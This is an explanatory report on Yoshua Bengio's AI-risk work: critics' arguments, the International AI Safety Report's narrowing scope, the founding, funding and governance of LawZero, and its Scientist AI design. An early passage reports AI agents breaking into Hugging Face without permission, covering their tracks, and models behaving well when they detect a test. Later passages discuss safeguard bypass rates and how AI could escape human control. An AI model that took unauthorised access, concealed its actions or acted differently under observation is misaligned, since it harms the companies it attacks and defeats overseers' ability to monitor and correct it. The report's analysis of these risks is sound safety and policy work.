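Bengio replied that scientists have a duty to warn the public about significant risks in their field and to help find solutions. He also argued that safety in advanced AI means trustworthiness and reliability, which the industry needs for lasting growth.

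### The critics' arguments after 2025

Janssen had hardened her position by the end of 2025. It is less clear whether Richards, Lajoie, Sridhar or Pineau has changed position since 2023. Others have continued to argue that the focus on catastrophic risk is a diversion. According to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, Alex Reisner of The Atlantic attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and concluded that imagined problems were dominating public conversations about AI, using Bengio as an example.

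The public's interest in extinction did not last as long as the critics had feared. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a March 2026 podcast from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, the McGill centre where Solomun had worked, began from the premise that people had moved on and were using AI to plan their children's birthday parties.

Four months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Gomez had assumed that AI would need people to give it access to sensitive systems, but these agents took access nobody had given them. The attack was on one company, which is far from all of society's sensitive systems, but the assumption no longer looks safe.

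The attack also weakens the argument about checkpoints. Richards and colleagues expected people to see serious danger coming, but the agents tried to cover their tracks, and Hugging Face did not know at first who was attacking it. A data centre or an automated mine is still hard to miss, but it is easy to miss software that hides its activity or a model that behaves well because it has detected a test.

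Richards had told Coutu that he expected AI to develop first as separate services, each with a limited job, and only later as agents with goals of their own. Agents arrived sooner than he expected, but AI still depends on people for its chips and electricity, so the essay's best argument against extinction still holds. Richards could also argue that the evidence falls short of the standard he set. By 2000, climate scientists had decades of measurements and models connecting emissions to warming, while AI researchers have a growing number of incidents but no accepted way to calculate the chance of a catastrophe.

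Richards and colleagues had listed cybersecurity among the current problems that deserved more attention than extinction. An AI system that breaks into a company against its developers' wishes is now such a problem, so people have a reason to study loss of control whatever they think the chance of extinction is. It also gives some support to Bengio's answer to Janssen, since a business that has read about Hugging Face has a good reason to wait for more reliable agents before letting them into its systems.

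## How does the International AI Safety Report treat fairness and social harms?

Blake Richards and his colleagues at Mila feared that governments would have room for only a few AI risks on their agendas, and that extinction would always be one of them. From November 2023, Bengio could influence those agendas directly as chair of a scientific review for governments, which later became the International AI Safety Report. The January 2025 edition had eight pages on bias and ten on loss of control, but the February 2026 edition has no section on bias, though it still has one on loss of control.

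### Who controls the text

The report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there agreed to support a review of research on "frontier AI" (the most capable general-purpose models), and the UK commissioned Bengio to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) gave the review a "narrowly defined scope". Bengio's team would summarise existing research on these models' capabilities and risks, but would not recommend policies.

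Bengio used the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model for the report, he explains in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a note on his website. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, but they have no such power over Bengio's report. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out rules for the first two publications. The United Nations and the countries at the summit each nominated an expert to an advisory panel. Bengio appointed the writers and a group of senior advisers, and had the final say on the report's scope and wording. If panel members could not agree on a point, he decided it, and anyone who still objected could publish a dissenting view in the report.

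The 2026 edition followed a similar process. More than 30 writers worked under Bengio and two lead writers. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups commented on the whole text. The writers made the changes they thought appropriate. The reviewers included OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as organisations that work on social harms, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain. Bengio had kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest.

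Governments therefore have a voice in the report but no veto, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for what it covers.

### Three editions

Seventy-five experts contributed to Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024). The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributors, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), had more than 100.

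| Does the topic have its own section? | Interim, May 2024 | First full, January 2025 | Second full, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Market concentration | Yes | Yes | No |
| Environment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two editions each had 13 sections on particular risks, and the 2026 edition has eight. Besides the four topics that the table shows were dropped, the 2026 edition leaves out the sections on copyright and on the global divide in AI research. It adds one on human autonomy.

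Between the two full editions, Bengio's team published short updates on fast-changing subjects. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, reviewed new AI capabilities and what they meant for biological risks, cybersecurity, jobs and human oversight. They touched on fairness by noting that most tests of AI models are only in English, which may make the models look more capable in other languages than they are. A November update with the same main title, also by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), covered safeguards and risk management. It reported, for example, that attackers given ten attempts still got past a model's defences about half the time.

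The 2026 edition still covers several present harms. Its sections on misuse include scams, blackmail and sexual images made of people without their consent. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, early evidence shows no overall fall in employment but less demand for junior staff in some fields that AI affects. The section on autonomy covers people who rely on AI so much that their own skills decline. Computer Weekly highlighted a study from that section in which clinicians became 6% worse at finding tumours unaided within three months of getting AI support.

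The 2026 edition deals with more than catastrophic risks, but it no longer covers the main subject of Mila's fairness research.

### What the 2025 edition found about bias

The 2025 International AI Safety Report defines bias as systematic errors that favour certain groups or worldviews and often lead to unfair outcomes. It concludes that general-purpose AI frequently shows bias by race, gender, age, disability, culture and political opinion, and that this causes "concrete harm". Its section on bias summarises more than a hundred studies of chatbots, image generators and older, more specialised systems, and includes no new experiments.

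Some of the clearest evidence came from image generators, which tended to draw pilots as men and hairdressers as women when researchers asked for pictures of people at work. One group of researchers found that white people were overrepresented in every field examined except for occupations such as pastor and rapper. If a user did not give an age, the generators mostly drew adults between 18 and 40.

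In studies of CV screening and news writing, models often favoured white women's names over Black women's names, but in some tests Black or Hispanic men fared worst. The International AI Safety Report therefore called the evidence on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups inconclusive. It also found much less research on some groups than on others. At a leading fairness conference in 2023, studies were twice as likely to deal with race and gender as with age.

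The newest findings concerned subtler kinds of bias. Language models responded differently to African American Vernacular English than to standard American English, so a user could get a different answer without mentioning race. One system also gave more conservative answers in the languages of more conservative societies.

The International AI Safety Report traced much of the bias in AI models to training data, which is mostly in English and reflects Western cultures. In its example, a model meant to help expectant mothers in rural Malawi would not work properly if its developers had trained it on data from mothers in urban Canada. Bias can also enter later, when annotators label the data, when developers choose a benchmark, or when a model learns from its users' reactions.

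Developers can try to remove bias by balancing the data, changing the training or correcting the outputs. The International AI Safety Report describes substantial progress with these methods but does not treat them as reliable, and a correction can create a new error. Google's Gemini, for example, produced pictures of women of colour as US senators in the 1800s, possibly because its developers had tried to make its images more diverse.

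Some of the difficulty is mathematical. The writers cited an "impossibility theorem", according to which a system may be unable to satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Suppose a program looks for a disease in two communities of 100 people. In the first community 50 people have the disease, and in the second only 20 do. The program finds 80% of the sick people in each and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy ones:

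| | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people it flags | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Healthy people it flags | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Share of flagged people who are sick | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The program makes mistakes at the same rate in both communities, which is one reasonable definition of fairness. But its warnings are right four times out of five in the first community and only half the time in the second. To make the warnings equally reliable, the developer would have to let the error rates differ, unless the program became perfect or the disease became equally common in both communities.

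The International AI Safety Report still supported efforts to reduce bias. It cited researchers who argue that a system can come close to meeting several definitions of fairness at once, and experiments that reduced bias with little loss of accuracy. It also recommended involving the people whom bias affects, while acknowledging that their participation would not settle every conflict of values. Most of this advice is in keeping with the Montreal Declaration.

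The section makes a strong case that models treat groups unequally in tests. It gives less evidence on how many people have lost a job or received worse medical care as a result. The International AI Safety Report warns that governments could find it hard to act because harm from discrimination is difficult to prove.

The evidence for loss of control was much weaker at the time. The next section of the International AI Safety Report called it a set of "hypothetical future scenarios" and said experts agreed that existing systems could not undermine human control. The report classed both problems as malfunctions of AI, which fits Bengio's argument that discrimination and rogue behaviour are both failures of alignment. But the two sections cite largely separate research.

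### Why the section disappeared

Bengio and colleagues state in a footnote to the 2026 edition that its scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The new edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which they define as risks that "arise at the frontier of AI capabilities".

In his foreword, Bengio says that he and his colleagues made the change after extensive consultation. He gives two reasons: frontier risks are so uncertain that a careful review of the evidence is especially useful, and a narrower report would complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI.

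The first reason is sensible for a report that tries to help governments where they know least. But it oddly turns the large body of research on bias into an argument for leaving bias out. An official who read only this report would learn very little about bias, which researchers have documented for years, and a lot about a risk that experts disagree on.

The definition of emerging risks doesn't fully explain the choice either. Software that helps doctors find tumours need not be close to the frontier of general-purpose AI, yet the 2026 edition covers the loss of skill among doctors who use it. The dialect studies tested the kind of language models that the report is about. Bengio and his colleagues could have kept a short section on new forms of bias without changing their definition.

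A better defence is that the 2026 edition returned to the report's original scope. In 2023 the UK asked for a narrow review of frontier AI, and the two earlier editions went well beyond that. The countries at Bletchley Park recognised fairness, privacy and human rights as important, but they did not ask Bengio to cover every effect of AI.

This looks like an example of what Richards feared, since a report with limited room kept loss of control and dropped bias. But loss of control did not take over the space, as its own section shrank from ten pages to eight while the whole chapter on risks shrank from 96 to 52. Its share of the chapter rose from about 10% to 15%, though page counts are only a rough guide because the layouts differ. Most of the change came from shortening the report.

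### Too narrow, or too gloomy?

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the advisory panel, criticised the interim edition on both counts, and Bengio's team printed his objections at the end.

Seoighe wanted more on how generative AI affects education, democracy and the information people receive. He also wanted the report to discuss human rights assessments, which examine, before a system is used, how it could affect people's rights. He called their absence "a significant omission". His request was close to the Montreal approach to responsible AI.

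In a note to the same edition, Bengio acknowledged that the team had left out many important issues or covered them only briefly. He attributed this to the short time available and promised more on the environment and on unequal access to AI. The 2025 edition included, as promised, 11 pages on the environment and a longer section on the global divide, but human rights assessments and education still had no sections of their own. The 2026 edition no longer covered the environment and the divide as separate topics.

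Seoighe, by contrast, thought the interim edition's tone was too negative and could leave policymakers with the impression that humanity's prospects were bleak whatever they did. That would be a serious fault in a report meant to help people make decisions. Bengio and the writers had said that they were assessing AI's risks rather than all its effects, and that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable". This answers part of the complaint, but a reader could accept both statements and still come away with a distorted picture, as someone might after reading only about a medicine's side effects.

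There is also a case for a narrower scope. Bengio had warned in 2024 that breadth and depth could conflict, and a team covering copyright law, carbon emissions and biological weapons would struggle to assess all of them well. Even so, the 2026 edition opens with a foreword by Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, who ties AI safety in poorer countries to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. The narrower scope made those concerns, among others, less prominent. Bengio and colleagues report that probably less than 10% of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but they no longer give the global AI divide its own section.

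Whether the narrower scope leaves a gap depends a lot on the United Nations panel, which published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five months after the second full edition of the Safety Report. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's seven subjects include economic effects, the environment, human rights and democracy, and child safety. Governments can therefore get a broader assessment from the panel's report.

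Bengio co-chairs that panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, so he has not left social harms entirely to others. When they launched the report, Bengio emphasised deceptive AI and the possibility of catastrophic harm, while Ressa doubted that the forces driving AI forward would deliver its promised benefits.

### The work at Mila

Bengio was Mila's scientific director when the UK chose him to lead the report, which Mila announced in *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*. The UK government published the report's rules in February 2024, while its technology secretary was in Montreal to meet Bengio at Mila.

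Mila remained involved in the report after Bengio gave up the directorship. On 19 May 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology decided to award Mila a £720,000 contract for the 2025/2026 report. According to the department's *International Resource* (2025), Mila's task was to "identify, source and recruit the experts needed to deliver the Report". The department chose Mila without a competition and expected the contract to run from 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026.

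At the exchange rate of the time, this was about C$1.3 million, equivalent to a little over 2% of Mila's income in 2024–25. The contract shows that Mila remained a base for Bengio's work on AI risk after he stepped down. It is weaker evidence that the UK preferred Mila to LawZero, because Bengio had launched LawZero only that June and it had no record comparable to Mila's work on two earlier editions.

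Most of the writing took place elsewhere. The lists of contributors give these numbers, leaving out Bengio and counting the scientific lead of the first two editions as a writer:

| Edition | Writers at Mila | All writers | Mila staff in the secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, 2024 | 2 | 17 | 1 |
| First full, 2025 | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| Second full, 2026 | 1 | 33 | 5 |

The secretariat organises the work, and in 2026 it also had nine people at the UK's AI Security Institute. Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the first two editions, is listed in the third as an adviser to Bengio, again with a Mila affiliation. He brings the number of people at Mila to seven, not counting the chair. LawZero is listed as an affiliation only for Bengio, who is also listed with Mila and the Université de Montréal.

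At least two of the seven came from Mila's responsible-AI side. Benjamin Prud'homme, who had run AI for Humanity and edited the book with UNESCO, worked in the secretariat for all three editions. Shalaleh Rismani, the only Mila writer in 2026, had studied the social harms of AI, measures of its ethical effects and the meaning of psychological harm. AJung Moon, who worked with her on some of that research, was an informal reviewer.

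Rismani is the more important case, because she went from research on social harms to writing about emerging risks. She was one of four core writers, a more senior role than most contributors had. Her work on psychological harm would have suited the section on human autonomy, but Bengio and colleagues credit the writers as a group, so her role does not show that she worked on loss of control. One writer is also a small sample from an institute with well over a thousand researchers.

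Some fairness specialists from outside Mila contributed only to the earlier editions. Deborah Raji, known for exposing racial and gender bias in commercial facial recognition, wrote for the interim and 2025 editions but not the 2026 one. She may have left for reasons unrelated to the report's scope, but her expertise was less relevant to the 2026 edition, which has no section on bias.

Mila's role could also be temporary. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries choose a long-term international host for the report.

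## Why was LawZero set up outside Mila, and what still ties them?

Bengio could rely on Mila employees for the International AI Safety Report, but he started a nonprofit, LawZero, for his technical work on catastrophic risk. LawZero aims to build Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without having goals. It works in Mila's building, and Mila's chief executive is one of LawZero's directors. But it has separate leaders, staff and money, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million, about five times Mila's yearly income.

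### From project to organisation

Bengio began the work that became LawZero in the spring of 2024, while he was still Mila's scientific director. According to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), he had concluded that public warnings weren't enough, because the big companies had ignored the call for a pause. The project grew inside Mila for about a year. Mila reported nearly $2 million in donations for Bengio's AI safety and policy work in 2024–25, and that money may have paid for some of the project.

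On 28 March 2025 Bengio stepped down as scientific director and took a newly created post, founder and scientific advisor. In the announcement from Mila (2025), he said he had taken up new research on AI safety "which is difficult to reconcile with the administrative obligations" of a scientific director. Neither he nor Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive, mentioned a new organisation there. LawZero became a nonprofit corporation in May, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), and Bengio launched it publicly on 3 June.

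By then it had more than 15 researchers and about US$30 million in donations, a sum reported in SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). In its launch announcement, LawZero (2025) named five donors:

- the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter
- Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype
- Open Philanthropy, the funder connected with effective altruism
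- Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation associated with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google
- the Silicon Valley Community Foundation

Bengio expected the money to support about 18 months of basic research.

Bengio shares the administration of LawZero with Sam Ramadori. LawZero made Ramadori its co-president and executive director on 19 June, Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio's non-profit lab*. Ramadori had run BrainBox AI, a Montreal startup that uses AI to make buildings more efficient. Bengio is the other co-president and directs the science.

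### The reasons they gave

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio wrote that he was founding the organisation "to prioritize safety over commercial imperatives". He compared AI development to driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, with competition between companies and countries pushing everyone to go faster. LawZero similarly said it was a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures".

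These are good reasons not to start a company, but they don't explain why the work had to leave Mila, which is also a nonprofit. Mila does depend on government grants and has contracts with industry, so an organisation funded entirely by donations would have been better insulated from government and industry. In June 2025 LawZero was more or less funded that way, but it no longer is.

Mila cited the demands on Bengio's time. This explains why he changed posts, but not why LawZero was set up outside Mila, since a professor who is too busy to direct an institute can still do his research there.

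Bengio's post and LawZero's launch announcement both list algorithmic bias among the dangers that the research should help to reduce, along with misuse and loss of control. No one presented LawZero as taking over catastrophic risk while fairness stayed at Mila. However, the two documents don't show how much of LawZero's research deals with bias.

### What Mila could have done itself

The public reasons don't fully explain why LawZero needed to be a separate organisation, so the rest has to be inferred from how Mila works.

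The most obvious difficulty with building Scientist AI at Mila is that it is one large system, which needs a team to work on connected parts for years, including dull parts such as preparing data. Mila's professors choose their own subjects, and its scientific director can only try to persuade them. Doctoral students are a poor substitute for engineers, because each needs their own thesis and then leaves. Bengio could have spent years persuading colleagues to contribute and still ended up with only loosely related papers.

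Mila can hire people directly, though, as it did for Biasly. The British government relied on this when it paid Mila to recruit experts for the Safety Report. *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl's (2026) essay on Bengio's overlapping roles, reports that the first reason the government gave for choosing Mila without a competition was Bengio's "unique relationship" with the report as its chair. The report needed writers who answered to Bengio, and Mila could employ them. The contract was due to start on the day LawZero launched, so Mila was still able to employ a team for Bengio at that point, and it had already housed the LawZero project for a year.

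What Mila probably couldn't do so easily was house a project of the size Bengio had in mind. At the exchange rate of the time, the first US$30 million was worth about C$41 million. Spread over 18 months, that comes to:

C$41 million ÷ 1.5 ≈ C$27 million a year

Mila's total income in 2024–25 was C$57.2 million, so one professor's project would have been nearly half the size of everything else the institute paid for. Universities often accept large gifts for a single purpose, and Mila could have kept the money in a separate account. But its managers and board would have had to give much of their attention to one project, and the other 196 professors might reasonably have asked how it would affect them.

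LawZero's need for computing power would have made this worse. It said in February 2026 that most of its spending would go on computing power. Mila has a computing cluster, but nearly 200 professors and over 1,200 students share it, and a single project that trains large models could use all of it. A separate organisation can buy the computing power it needs without having to share it.

Donors may also have preferred a separate body, though none has given this as a reason. Someone who gives money to prevent a catastrophe wants it spent on that rather than on other work, such as wildfire mapping, and a board with a single mission offers more assurance of this than a promise from a general institute.

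Size and control over staff explain the split better than Bengio's painful arguments with colleagues in 2023. He kept his place on Mila's scientific council, and Mila hosted the project and then helped to govern the organisation, which would be odd after a falling-out.

### Upstairs at Mila

LawZero's offices are on the second floor of Mila's headquarters in Mile-Ex. Desmarais reported in *'Godfather' of AI Yoshua Bengio launches non-profit to make AI safer* that it was already working out of Mila when it launched. Sharing a building makes it easy for a fairness researcher to have lunch with someone who studies deceptive AI, but they would still need a reason to meet.

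Several people connect the two organisations. Catherine Saine, LawZero's vice-president of development and operations, moved there from Mila in late 2025. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that many of LawZero's researchers have connections to Mila, which could mean anything from a current post to an old degree. LawZero's *Team* page also lists an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a full professor at Polytechnique Montréal, two of the institutions whose professors belong to Mila. Others on the page include the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and the heads of METR and Transluce, two organisations that study how AI models behave. Most are people one would expect at a safety laboratory. None of the job titles mentions fairness or ethics, though some people's work may cover more than their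 titles show.

Bengio is the strongest personal link. When he gave up the directorship, he remained a core academic member of Mila, a member of its scientific council and a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. He also kept supervising dozens of master's and doctoral students at the Université de Montréal. Those students are a natural route for ideas and recruits between Mila and LawZero, but Mila's announcement came before LawZero's launch and doesn't show how many of them work on Scientist AI.

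LawZero and Mila also have a formal arrangement. LawZero called Mila its "operating partner" when it announced its launch, its new co-president and its first large grant of the summer. None of these announcements defines the term. It might cover only rent, payroll and other office services, or it might also include research. The first seems more likely, since both organisations would want to advertise a joint research programme.

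Outsiders still confuse LawZero with Mila. In November 2026, the introduction to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine essay about LawZero, credited Mila with building Scientist AI. Such confusion adds to Mila's reputation for catastrophic-risk research, even though Mila doesn't employ LawZero's team or control its budget.

### From US$30 million to C$300 million

LawZero grew steadily for its first year and then received an offer of a completely different size.

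| Date | Money | Staff and plans |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About US$30 million in donations | More than 15 researchers |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation grant; total above US$35 million | Work on safety tests and algorithms |
| February 2026 | Federal letter of intent, with no public sum | About 30 staff, with a campaign to reach over 200 |
| July 2026 | Request for federal help with growth and computing | About 40 staff, with a plan for 100 within a year |
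| September 2026 | Up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany | A Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada |

LawZero (2025) announced the Gates grant on 25 August and said the money would support Scientist AI, which might help with drug discovery as well as safety. The amount is not public, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. The grant was probably no more than a few million dollars, since LawZero's total funding rose from about US$30 million to a little over US$35 million.

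On 14 February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's research as a possible area for cooperation. Five days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in New Delhi that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). LawZero couldn't yet say how much money it wanted. Ramadori was still asking for federal money in July, and by then he hoped LawZero would have well over 300 staff in the coming years.

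The two countries announced the larger commitment on 16 September, at the ALL IN conference in Montreal. LawZero will use it to hire researchers, open the Berlin office and get computing power through two Canadian data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. Only part of the computing infrastructure will be in Canada, according to Fortin (2026) in *ALL IN 2026*.

Riehl wrote that LawZero had "secured" the C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) described it in the headline of its own announcement as a commitment of "up to" that amount. LawZero may therefore receive less.

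Neither Riehl nor Fortin reports what each country will pay, over how many years or on what conditions. In February, Ottawa was reportedly discussing more than $100 million. If it settled on about that much, Germany would pay up to two-thirds of the total. But Ottawa's figure could easily have changed over seven months of negotiation.

The number of years makes a big difference to the comparison with Mila:

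| If LawZero received the full C$300 million over | Amount per year | Compared with Mila's income of C$57.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | C$100 million | 175% |
| 5 years | C$60 million | 105% |
| 10 years | C$30 million | 52% |

Even spread over ten years, the money would give LawZero, which had about 40 staff in July, half as much as Mila, which has 1,400 professors and students. The comparison is a bit unfair to LawZero, because universities pay Mila's professors and computing is very expensive. A team that trains large models needs far more of it than a fairness researcher who studies hiring records. Still, the commitment is six times the $50 million that the June federal strategy gave the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which is supposed to serve the whole country.

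There is little sign that LawZero took money that could have gone to Mila's work on fairness. Ottawa justified the spending largely as a way to make Canada more independent in technology. Solomon said it would strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity", and the February declaration with Germany was about reducing dependence on foreign suppliers. Fairness work such as a study of misogyny in film dialogue would not have competed for that budget. Mila itself might have, and in the same month it was negotiating for federal money of its own to develop open-source AI.

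The new money will probably loosen LawZero's ties to Mila. A staff of 300 is unlikely to fit on one floor of Mila's building, the Berlin office won't share a building with Mila, and LawZero will rely less on other organizations' computers.

### Who oversees LawZero

LawZero had been operating for seven months when LawZero (2026) named its board of directors in January. The six members are:

- Maria Eitel, the chair, who founded the Nike Foundation and Girl Effect, a charity for adolescent girls in poverty
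- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former judge on California's Supreme Court
- Yuval Noah Harari, the historian and author of *Sapiens*
- Valérie Pisano, Mila's president and chief executive
- John Rose, former chief executive of the engine maker Rolls-Royce
- Bengio

Two of the six therefore hold posts at Mila. This ties the organisations more closely than the shared building does, because Pisano helps oversee LawZero's strategy and could propose joint work with Mila. She also has a conflict of interest whenever both organisations want the same federal money or researcher. Directors usually handle such conflicts by leaving the room for the decision, but at LawZero they would have to do so fairly often.

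The board's priorities for 2026 included fundraising, computing and a bigger international presence. Its members know a lot about law, business and public life, but Bengio is the only AI researcher among them. The other directors may find it hard to tell if he is wrong about Scientist AI, though they are better placed to notice if LawZero drifts from its mission. The board also has some experience of inequality through Eitel's charity work and Pisano's background, which includes co-founding a project on diversity and female leadership, though neither does fairness research.

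Two former prime ministers, Stefan Löfven of Sweden and Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand, sit on a separate Global Advisory Council. The posts are unpaid, according to LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026).

### Donors and advisers

In 2023 Bengio denied being affiliated with the Future of Life Institute or being an effective altruist. Two years later the institute and Open Philanthropy were among LawZero's first donors. Critics who think that a small group of wealthy people has set the agenda for catastrophic risk can now point to a direct connection, but the donations don't make his denial untrue, and there is no evidence that either donor influences the research.

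Schmidt and Bill Gates made their fortunes at Google and Microsoft, two of the companies whose race for better AI worries Bengio. LawZero's general answer is that it is a nonprofit, so donors can't own shares in it. That protects it from investors, but does less to counter the ordinary reluctance to upset a donor who might give again. Having several donors helps more, and the governments' money should make LawZero less dependent on any of them.

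It also makes LawZero more dependent on governments, whose pressure its founders wanted to avoid. Bengio advises the Canadian government, which funds LawZero, as chair of the group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute and as a member of the federal AI advisory council.

Kahl raises the same problem in Britain. In July 2025 the British government put Bengio on the expert advisory board of its Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. The Government of Canada (2025), a partner in the fund, announced grants of up to $1.8 million each, plus computing time. By February 2026 the project was supporting 60 pieces of research, including Bengio's at LawZero. The grant provides up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff and overheads.

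When a member of the House of Lords asked about this in October 2026, the government answered that the advisory board had no role in choosing which projects to fund. That removes the most serious worry. But the peer had also asked which interests the board members had declared and whether any of them had stepped aside, and the government did not answer that. An adviser can also help shape what a fund looks for without choosing the winners, and Kahl found no public record of whether the board had done so before the first call for proposals. He stresses that these are questions for the institutions and not accusations against Bengio, which seems right. Governments keep asking for Bengio's help, so they should be able to show how they handle the overlaps between his roles.

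### Something to sell

LawZero also intends to develop products to sell. Saine told Patriquin there were "multiple pathways" for the technology. The first is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing AI models. LawZero might also work with companies such as Cohere to build its methods into their systems, and it might eventually offer a complete model as an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

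A nonprofit can sell products as long as it puts the proceeds back into its work, and a guardrail can prevent catastrophes only if people use it. Guardrails are also likely to have a market. Patriquin cites a forecast that annual sales of products for managing AI's risks will reach US$21 billion by 2035, partly because insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI.

But customers create commercial pressure too. If a bank buys the guardrail and finds that it blocks one in twenty of the harmless things its AI agents try to do, the bank will ask for a more permissive setting. LawZero will find it hard to refuse if the bank's money covers a large part of its salaries. OpenAI also began as a nonprofit, and it created a profit-making arm when it needed more money for computing.

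Ramadori and Saine avoided Patriquin's questions about how much money Scientist AI could make, and described it as a way to save the world. Ramadori said that if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, "we'll still be opening champagne bottles in this place". He may well mean it, but LawZero would find it easier to welcome that outcome while donors and governments were funding it than after it had hired 300 people and come to rely on sales.

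## How is LawZero's Scientist AI meant to work?

LawZero's possible products, from a guardrail to a complete model, all depend on Scientist AI, which would predict what will happen without preferring one outcome to another. Scientist AI is still mostly a design. Bengio and his co-authors have published a long mathematical argument that it should be safe, but very few tests of it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) set out the design four months before LawZero's launch. Twelve of the 13 authors listed Mila as an affiliation, so the idea developed inside the institute.

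### Intelligence without goals

Bengio and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each of which comes in degrees. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system, so a brilliant but completely paralysed person has almost none. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing.

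Bengio and his co-authors argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to escape human control, so removing one should prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI would keep its intelligence but have no goals. Its only action would be to answer a question with a probability. It would also keep no memory between questions, because an agent has to remember what it is trying to do.

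Bengio and colleagues think nobody knows a reliable way to give an AI good goals, which would be an obvious alternative. Instructions can have loopholes, as Bengio warned in 2023. Even with perfect instructions, a system may learn a slightly different goal that makes it behave the same way during training but differently afterwards.

The proposal assumes that a system can be intelligent without having goals. This is clearly true of narrow systems, such as a weather model that forecasts hurricanes. But Scientist AI would also have to predict the behaviour of people who lie and scheme, which requires a good understanding of goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that a scientist can study such behaviour without adopting it. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it in a machine with broad, human-level knowledge.

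### Explanations and answers

The design has two parts. A "world model" generates explanations of the evidence in statements that people can read, and an "inference machine" uses those explanations to answer questions.

Both parts follow Bayesian reasoning, a standard way of adjusting beliefs to fit evidence. An explanation gains credibility when it predicted what happened. If two explanations start out equally credible, and an observation had an 80% chance under one and a 20% chance under the other, their credibilities become 80% and 20%. Shorter explanations also start out more credible. Each extra bit of information needed to state an explanation halves its starting credibility, so one that is 10 bits longer starts out 1,024 times less credible.

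Bengio and colleagues use the board game Go to explain why they separate the world model from the inference machine. The rules of Go fit on a page of computer code, but playing well takes a large neural network. The researchers expect that describing how the world works will likewise take much less data than answering every question about it. The world model could then generate artificial examples for training the inference machine.

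LawZero also wants to label most of the training text as something that somebody claimed. An ordinary language model learns to continue a text as a person would, whether or not the person was right. Under LawZero's plan, if someone writes on a website that the Earth is flat, the training data would record only that the claim was made there, and the system would have to estimate separately whether it is true. Bengio (2025) called this a "truthification pipeline" in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. It should let people ask what the system has concluded, rather than what a person would say.

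### The guardrail calculation

Suppose an AI agent that looks after a hospital's computers proposes to install a software patch, the kind of action that *AI Safety* (2026) uses to illustrate a guardrail. Scientist AI has three explanations of what it knows about the patch. It estimates the chance of serious harm under each one and multiplies that by the explanation's credibility:

| Explanation | Credibility | Chance of harm if true | Credibility × chance |
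|---|---|---|---|
| The patch is sound | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| It conflicts with older equipment | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| An attacker has tampered with it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Adding up the last column gives the overall chance of harm:

0.0007 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1007, or about 10%

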